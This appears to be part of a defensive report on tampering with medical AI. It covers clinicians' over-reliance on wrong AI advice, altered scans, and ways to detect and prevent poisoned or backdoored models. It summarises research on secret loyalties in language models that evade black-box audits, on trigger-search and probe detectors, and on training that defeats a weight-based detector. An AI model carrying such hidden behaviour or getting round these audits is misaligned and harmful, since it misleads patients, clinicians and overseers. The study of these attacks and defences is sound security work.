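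Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect with mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

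*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so clinicians may be misled by wrong advice from people as well as from AI.

### Altered scans

A radiologist who doubts a model's advice can check it against the scan. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues altered the scans, using a neural network to add or remove lung nodules (growths that may be cancerous). Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added cancer to 30, removed it from 30 and left 20 unchanged.

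The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans. On the altered scans, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when it added cancer and 96% of the time when it removed cancer. One radiologist noticed some noise where a nodule had been, but none reported anything else unusual.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones. Between them, the radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 healthy sites. They did much better with crude fakes. When the researchers pasted in a nodule cut from another scan, one radiologist identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten real scans.

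Three readers are too few for precise estimates, and the experiment tested altered scans rather than an altered model. The result is still relevant to AI because the altered scans also fooled a cancer-detection model that had won a $1 million competition. If a doctor and a model read the same altered scan, their agreement doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, just as two computers infected with fast16 can produce the same wrong result.

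General-purpose AI can now make convincing fakes as well. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to pick out AI-generated chest X-rays, which radiologists would not be looking for in their ordinary work. The radiologists spotted 45% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real images. When the AI had started from a real patient's normal X-ray, which is closer to tampering, they spotted only 34%.

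### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Two recent trials tested doctors who had trained in the use of AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

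Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These scores are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make doctors safe from wrong AI advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

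Warnings helped in the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in its advice on three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, that group saw a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating, which the researchers derived from three different language models. It scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

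No group received error-free advice, so the trial can't show how much of the harm from wrong advice the warnings prevented. The traffic light also depended on other models detecting errors first, so the trial partly tested automated checking. It doesn't show that a general reminder to be careful would work.

### Citations, explanations and confidence scores

Developers often add information, such as a list of sources, to an AI's answer to help doctors judge it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. They planted no errors, so CORA's mistakes were its own. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own.

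The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. Still, the doctors were good at rejecting answers that looked unsupported but poor at rejecting wrong answers that looked well supported.

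Explanations raise the same difficulty. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. Here too, the mistakes were GPT-4's own. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

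| What the radiologists saw | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | How often they gave it when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91% to 94% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot errors. It clearly did better than the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the single diagnosis seems to have come mainly from cases where GPT-4 was right. A tampered model could also produce plausible reasoning for a false diagnosis.

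Confidence scores did not reliably keep pathologists from following wrong AI advice either. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI. They found 88.8% of invasive cancers with AI and 82.7% without it. But in 19 of 312 readings of cancer slides, the pathologist and the model both missed the cancer. The model's predictions in these cases were all labeled low-confidence, and the less experienced pathologists still followed some that were badly wrong.

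A more drastic option is to hide predictions that are probably wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for respiratory failure. On the conditions the model got wrong, the clinicians' accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. It was 55% when the system hid these predictions and notified the clinicians that it deferred to them.

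The clinicians also failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. A real system would probably do worse, because it would not have the correct diagnoses, which the researchers used to decide which predictions to hide.

### Experience, deciding first and second readers

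Some doctors do resist bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents near the end of their training, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

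This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy. The errors were probably easier to spot in the Turkish study, because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and the residents read a description of the findings that contradicted those estimates. The radiologists had to interpret real images, and the first ten suggestions had given them good reason to trust the system. Experience probably helps most when the doctor has clear evidence against the AI.

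Hospitals can also ask doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer. The dermatologists who used CORA did this, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time. Writing down an answer first gives only partial protection if the doctor can still change it. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* includes a proposal to go further by having the radiologist start the diagnosis and the AI do complementary work, such as writing the report.

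Doctors may still benefit from AI if they form their own opinion before seeing its advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors received its opinion before or after forming their own.

A second doctor who reads without AI can catch some errors, and the earlier calculation suggests that this can greatly reduce the total harm. In the pathology study, the model and pathologist both missed a cancer in 19 readings. In 5 of these, the same pathologist had found the cancer when reading without AI, which gives a rough idea of how many such errors a second reader might catch. In the other 14, the pathologist had missed the cancer without AI too, so a second reader might well have missed it.

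*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written during ordinary work by doctors who had and had not received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. It found no detectable difference, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessment. But the trial did not plant errors, so it doesn't show that they would have caught any.

### Which errors doctors catch and which they miss

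Doctors are best at catching errors that contradict something they can see. They also seem better at catching false alarms than omissions. The pathology model misclassified a less serious lesion as invasive cancer on three slides, and the pathologists corrected all three, even though the model had assigned high confidence to two. A doctor can examine a lesion the AI has flagged, but has to search the whole image to find one it has missed. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in the drafts from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions were particularly hard to spot.

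Plausible errors are much more dangerous than obvious ones, especially when an apparently relevant source supports them or when checking takes a lot of work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If an attacker made a model miss early tumours, the omissions would be both plausible and hard to check.

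Errors were probably more common in the trials than they are in practice. Researchers often planted them in 30% to 50% of cases so that a short session would contain enough to measure, and doctors who see that many errors may become suspicious. But most of the trials used written or simulated cases, and doctors may take more care when a real patient could be harmed. None of the trials followed doctors for months to see whether they became more or less careful.

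Errors confined to a small group of patients are much rarer than those in the trials. In the earlier example, the narrow fault causes one extra missed cancer in 20,000 scans, or one every 20 days. If ten radiologists share the work equally, each sees such a case about once every 200 days. A radiologist who catches one will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since the model already misses a cancer every day without tampering. Finding the pattern requires combining results from many doctors and comparing patient groups, which is a job for automated monitoring.

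## How well methods of detecting tampering work

Tools for detecting tampering inspect the training data, the finished model or its outputs in use. Tampering is probably rare, so even an accurate tool can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a public site hosts 10,000 models and attackers have tampered with 10 of them. A scanner that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

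An alarm from this scanner is much more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If investigators think there is a 50% chance that an intruder altered a particular model, an alarm raises that chance to about 99%.

### Checking the training data

Developers can look for poisoned examples before training by having a program score each example for how unusual or harmful it seems. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this on a hidden loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight language model, to encourage political violence and other extreme acts when the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit a particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

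The researchers also mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
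| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

As poisoned conversations became a smaller share of the data, the proportion of top-rated conversations that were actually poisoned fell from 71% to 33%. This happened because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The check did not clearly get worse at recognising them. Each time, it found between a third and a half of them and gave the top rating to two clean conversations. These counts are very small, so the true rates could be quite different.

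Lamerton and Roger call dataset checks a primary line of defence and argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But at these rates, 100 conversations with no poison would also produce about two top ratings. If 0.1% of a million conversations were poisoned and the rates stayed the same, reviewers would have to find about 400 poisoned conversations among more than 20,000 clean ones with the same rating.

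This poisoned data was also easy to recognise because it urged people to commit violence. A genuine chest X-ray with the wrong label contains nothing alarming, so somebody has to read the X-ray again to find the mistake. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft training data that looks harmless and passes such checks.

A filter also cannot catch data that never passes through it. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, therefore recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. Auditors could then search the saved data if the finished model behaved oddly.

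### Questioning the finished model

In a black-box audit, the auditor can question the model but has no access to its training data or weights. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple black-box techniques on their loyal models, including asking the model directly whom it served and writing the start of a confession for it to finish. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. With the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in at most 17% of attempts, and in at most 3% on models trained with diluted poison.

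Another test used Petri, an AI agent that plays the user in longer scenarios. Without full information about the loyalty, Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. When it was told both the politician and the activating condition, the three main models behaved loyally in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so these results mean little without a comparison to models that lack that training.

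Repeating the questions with other politicians' names provided a useful comparison. With the five simple techniques and full information, the medium-sized model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor with a short list of suspects could test each one this way, but the work grows with every combination of suspect and activating condition.

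Forethought guessed in a January 2026 note that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. These results are evidence against that, at least for a loyalty this narrow. The narrowness also limits the damage. Models trained on diluted poison showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits. The audits may have failed partly because the behaviour is fragile and would seldom appear in ordinary use either.

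Broader favouritism is easier to notice. For example, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, mentions a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions.

Auditors do better if they can put the same questions to the suspect model and the original model it was built from. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested this on models that insert planted content whenever they do a certain task, for example by mentioning Guatemala in every poem they write. The task itself activates the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to search for. Their method gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which the models' predictions differ most. It then looks for words that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers to those tasks but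 never appear in the original model's.

The method caught 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and named the right task. It did much better on strong attacks, catching 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. The method needed the original model to tell poisoned models from clean ones. When the researchers removed the original from the word search and told the program which task to examine, the search flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones.

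The method misses planted content that the original model also produces. For example, one attack made the suspect model write about birds, which the original often did too. The auditor also has to include the poisoned task among those tested. When the researchers left it out, the method rated 100 of the 108 models clean.

### Searching for the trigger

With access to the weights, a program can search for an input that activates a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early tool from 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each category the model can output, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put almost any image in that category. Making a clean model classify everything as a stop sign normally takes a large patch. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger already does this, so the attacker's category needs a much smaller patch than the others. Neural Cleanse flags the model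 if one category stands out like this. The patch it found for that category resembles the trigger.

The method works best when there are many categories to compare. A scan-reading model that answers only "normal" or "abnormal" leaves almost nothing to compare. The method also assumes that a patch on the image is enough to change the tested model's answer, and it failed to detect either BadBone or HAMLOCK.

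Language models are much harder to search. They choose from tens of thousands of tokens, and both the trigger and the response can be several tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five tokens.

The largest public test of detection tools was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast, but it worked best on small models and when the defender had other models for comparison. Searching for triggers took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

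Detectors that scored well in these tests did not always do well on other backdoors. In one round with language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. When the testers tried the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did about as well on weaker backdoors as on stronger ones. It matters which of these results is typical, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time.

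Clean models also set off false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass can act much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". An attacker could exploit one, so the alarm has some use, but it doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

The report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Its tests did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Less than two weeks after the date on the report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a Microsoft scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It makes the model reveal likely triggers itself:

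1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and often reproduce them, trigger included.
2. It collects fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would normally write.
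4. It ranks the fragments by how strongly they show these signs.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for this, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. This is a very good result, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms among the 10,000 models on the public site.

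Backdoors with varied responses are harder to find. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through the supplier's service. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, not on models that read images, and warns that it is not a "silver bullet".

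Microsoft's scanner may also miss a trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short random outputs was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not use Microsoft's 510 settings, so they tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the scanner itself.

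*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of searching for triggers in about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in these tests knew what bad behaviour to look for but had no clean model for comparison. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

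Hughes and colleagues had more success with a simple program that tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had put the planted trigger on the list of tokens to try, so they showed only that a defender can recognise a trigger when it is already among the candidates. Trying every pair of those tokens would mean testing about 576 million candidates. The researchers also noticed that poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could be a useful warning even if nobody finds the trigger.

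### Reading the model's internal activity

Defenders can also monitor a model's internal activity for signs that an input contains a trigger, often with a linear probe. To build one, the defender records the activity on inputs that activate the backdoor and on inputs that do not, averages each set, and takes the difference between the averages. This difference gives a direction, and the probe scores each new input by how far its activity lies along it.

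Reese and colleagues tested probes for backdoor activation on 40 language models. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen input that activated the backdoor above one that did not, so guessing would give 50%. The average was 99.8% when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports almost perfect separation between the two kinds of input in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger.

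In both cases, the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to build the detectors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes built without this knowledge, which were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. These probes scored above 99% on the same kind of measure. Lamerton and Roger note that it is not yet known whether such probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

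A probe can raise an alarm only after someone uses the trigger. Attempts to work out an unknown trigger from a model's internal activity have been less successful. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe methods that recovered triggers such as a particular year from toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though the researchers knew what the backdoor did.

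### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

Comparing a model with a trusted copy is the most reliable way to find direct edits, because it reveals any changed weight, whatever the edit does and however rare its trigger. If nobody was supposed to change the model, the check also produces almost no false alarms, so it works even when tampering is very rare.

AI agents missed many of the Lazarus edits when they could not see the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights.

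The check is harder if the hospital or its supplier has fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning may legitimately change most of the weights. Someone then has to judge whether the changes look suspicious. Help Net Security reports that, according to Microsoft's guidance, ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes widely, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

A backdoor installed by fine-tuning leaves a fainter pattern. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for it by measuring how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. These measurements alone are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tuned versions and looks for the token that stands out. One backdoored model agreed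 with a user's wrong answers when it saw the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

The detection method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two small language models. But Khilar then built an attack that penalises the telltale pattern during training, and the method failed on all eight models tested. Their backdoors still worked every time, and they were as accurate as before on normal questions. The models were also far smaller than most in current use.

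Comparing the hospital's copy with the original won't reveal tampering if the original was already poisoned, because the two will match. Inspecting the original more closely may not help, since researchers have proved that some kinds of model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Comparing files also misses changes made in memory, as with fast16, or in the chip, as with HAMLOCK.

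### Checking the model while it is in use

A hospital can detect changes to a scan-reading system by running a fixed set of scans through the model every night and comparing each result with the one the model gave for the same scan when it was installed. Such a model can normally give exactly the same result each time, so a difference shows that something has changed, whether in the weights, the cut-off, the software or the hardware.

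Rerunning a fixed test set and checking for changed answers takes far fewer cancers than estimating sensitivity from new patients. The narrow fault in the worked example lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80% in a group with 5% of the cancers, so it changes the answer for at least one in ten of that group's cancers. If the test set contains 30 of them, the chance that at least one answer changes is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A hospital that doesn't know which group to include would need about 600 cancers of all kinds for a similar chance. The test can reveal overnight a change that would take years to show up in the pooled results of new patients.

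One way to detect tampering is to rerun a fixed set of test cases and compare the answers with those recorded on the first run. This cannot reveal tampering that happened before the first run, because the wrong answers are then part of the record. It also misses a backdoor whose trigger is not in the set, and an attacker who obtains the set can make the altered model still give the old answers. The method is harder to use with a chatbot that words its answers differently each time.

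Comparing the model's answers with patients' true diagnoses can reveal faults present from the start. The hospital can do this for past patients before it starts using the model, and for new patients afterwards. It has to check each patient group separately, which works only for groups that it records and that have enough confirmed cases.

Hospitals could also give the same case to several models and have doctors review the cases where the models disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose such a system, called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). For a pneumonia detector, the hospital would run the current version alongside its two previous versions and models from other suppliers. Radiologists would review cases where the current version disagreed with the older ones about particular groups of patients. For a chatbot that advises doctors, the hospital would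 compare models from several companies.

MEDLEY, a proposed method for detecting tampering, has no test results. Abtahi and colleagues label its uses against their eight hypothetical attacks "unvalidated". They have not assessed how much computing it would need or whether hospitals could run it.

In the scan example, the model reads 1,000 scans a day, flags 65 and misses one of ten cancers. A second model that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors would flag about 54 of the scans that the first model called normal, and doctors would have to read these again. If an attacker then caused the broad fault, the number would rise to about 55. Nobody would notice tampering from that increase, but the second model would flag nine out of ten of the extra missed cancers, giving doctors a chance to catch them.

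That benefit shrinks if the models make the same mistakes. Older versions may have been poisoned in the same way, and models from different suppliers may share training data or start from the same general-purpose model. A hospital would need to know how each model was made before treating the models' agreement as independent evidence.

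## Preventing tampering and repairing a compromised system

A hospital can find out how a supplier made a model only if somebody recorded the process at the time and nobody could alter the record later. Many preventive measures keep such records. Most of the others make it harder for one person acting alone to change a model, its data or its code.

### What a signature on a model shows

The team that trains a model is usually not the team that puts it to use, as OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group) points out, so users need a way to check what they have received. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a standard for this. As NVIDIA describes it, the supplier signs all the files in a release together:

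1. The supplier computes a cryptographic hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key.
3. The customer checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If it is valid, the list came from the supplier and nobody has altered it.
4. The customer computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If they all match, these are the files that the supplier signed.

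If an attacker changes a single weight, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list of hashes. If the attacker also changes the list to match, its signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the private key. With SHA-256, a common hash function, finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2 to the power of 256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

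A hash without a signature gives less protection because suppliers often publish it on the same website as the file, and an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other.

Attackers can also steal signing keys. The people who published malicious versions of LiteLLM used a stolen publishing password. Users who checked for a signature would have noticed that it was missing, unless the attackers had also stolen a signing key kept in the same release system. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by replacing the permanent key with one that expires a few minutes after the developer logs in. It also records each signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures under its name that it did not make.

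A valid signature shows that a model hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but it doesn't show that the model was sound to begin with. NVIDIA, for example, signs its models just before publishing them. If someone had poisoned the training data months earlier, the signature would still be valid.

Even a sound, signed model can misbehave if its signature doesn't cover everything that runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model, which suppliers often leave unsigned. It reports that signing the whole package and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but that suppliers rarely do this on open model-sharing sites. Compression causes a similar problem because a compressed model is a different file with a different hash, so the signature on the original does not cover it. *What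 You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap".

Suppliers are adopting signatures faster than customers are checking them. NVIDIA signs every model in its public catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Some of its software automatically compares downloads with expected hashes, but customers have to verify the signatures themselves. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) likewise found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat, a software company, ships a tool that automates the check, but only for jobs that an administrator has marked.

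### Protecting the code

Developers can sign each change they make to a program's source code, which makes it harder for an intruder to submit changes under someone else's name, but most don't. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion changes to public code. That figure probably overstates how many people sign deliberately, because the code-sharing site GitHub automatically signs changes made through its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of all changes in popular projects, but on only 9.7% after excluding bots and changes made through the website.

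Signed source code does not protect users if an attacker replaces the finished program. Attackers apparently did this to LiteLLM, whose source code was clean. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that several companies introduced in 2021, addresses this with signed build records. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a record lists the system that built the program, the settings it used and the program's components. A checking tool then compares the record with what the user expects, such as the right source code and build system, as *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024) explains. If the attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly, as the company believes, those versions would have failed this check. But an attacker who had altered the source code or taken over the build system could have obtained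 a valid record.

SLSA fits AI less well than ordinary software, because most of a model's behaviour comes from its training data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) says that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where the data came from and how a model has changed over time. It proposes a system that would check claims about both before a model's release, but says that subtle backdoors may need separate tests.

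Pinning protects a developer from bad updates to other people's software. The developer records the exact version and hash of each outside package, and the computer installs nothing else. A hospital that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious ones, which were available for a few hours at most. But pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly. It does not protect against a package that was already malicious when the developer pinned it.

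Two-person approval means that nobody can put a change into use without a colleague's agreement, so a saboteur has to recruit or deceive a colleague. A reviewer can still easily miss a subtle change in a long program. Banerjee and Aarne recommend two-person approval for deploying models and for changing datasets and the filters that screen them. They also want someone independent to confirm that the deployed model is the approved one.

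The approval rule also has to cover everything that affects the result. Requiring approval for changes to the team's tracked code would not have stopped the alleged sabotage at ByteDance, which was in software installed on the training machines.

There is much more evidence about how many people use these controls than about how many attacks they stop. The LiteLLM case suggests that build records and pinning would have helped against one real attack, but a more determined attacker might have found another way in.

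### Protecting the training data

Hashes can protect training data as well as models. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and attackers can take over addresses that have lapsed. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that the maker of such a list include a hash for every item, so that anyone who downloads an item can discard it if the hash does not match. This check also rejects some harmless images, because even recompressing an image changes its hash.

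Wikipedia needs a different defence because its text is supposed to change. It publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can insert false text just before a copy is made, and the copy will keep that text even if editors soon correct the live page. The NSA suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. For images and captions collected from the open web, a developer could accept only pairs that appear on many different sites, so an attacker would have to control many sites.

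These measures rely heavily on filters that screen data for poison. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must plant 250,000. At 1,680 tokens each, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, those documents make up only about 0.0004% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne use a similar calculation to argue that even very accurate filters let too much through. The attacker's difficulty is getting 250,000 documents onto pages that the developer will collect.

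An attacker could also target the filters, either by replacing a good filter with a worse one or by studying one to learn what it misses. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly adding samples that the filter should catch, to test whether it still works. They also suggest splitting the filtering between teams so that nobody knows the whole system, but they acknowledge that this slows work down and could make the filters worse.

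### Inventories of models and data

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum information it recommends including. For each model, this includes a hash, the producer, and any earlier model it was built from. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers ordinary software.

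An inventory can save a lot of time after an attack, though it does not prevent one. When news of a malicious package or poisoned dataset breaks, a hospital with a good inventory can look up whether any of its systems use it, instead of having to ask every supplier, some of whom may not know.

Public models are poorly documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that the base model was listed for 29.6% of them and the training datasets for only 7.1%. These figures may understate how well the models people rely on are documented, since only 7.7% of the 1.92 million had received even one "like" and a large share may be experiments that nobody else uses.

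Software can generate an inventory automatically, but the inventory can't include information that nobody recorded. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that inventories generated for Hugging Face models had all the required fields but often lacked meaningful descriptions of the model and its limitations. A buyer who only checks that the required fields are present could therefore learn very little about where the model came from.

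### Recording and repeating the training run

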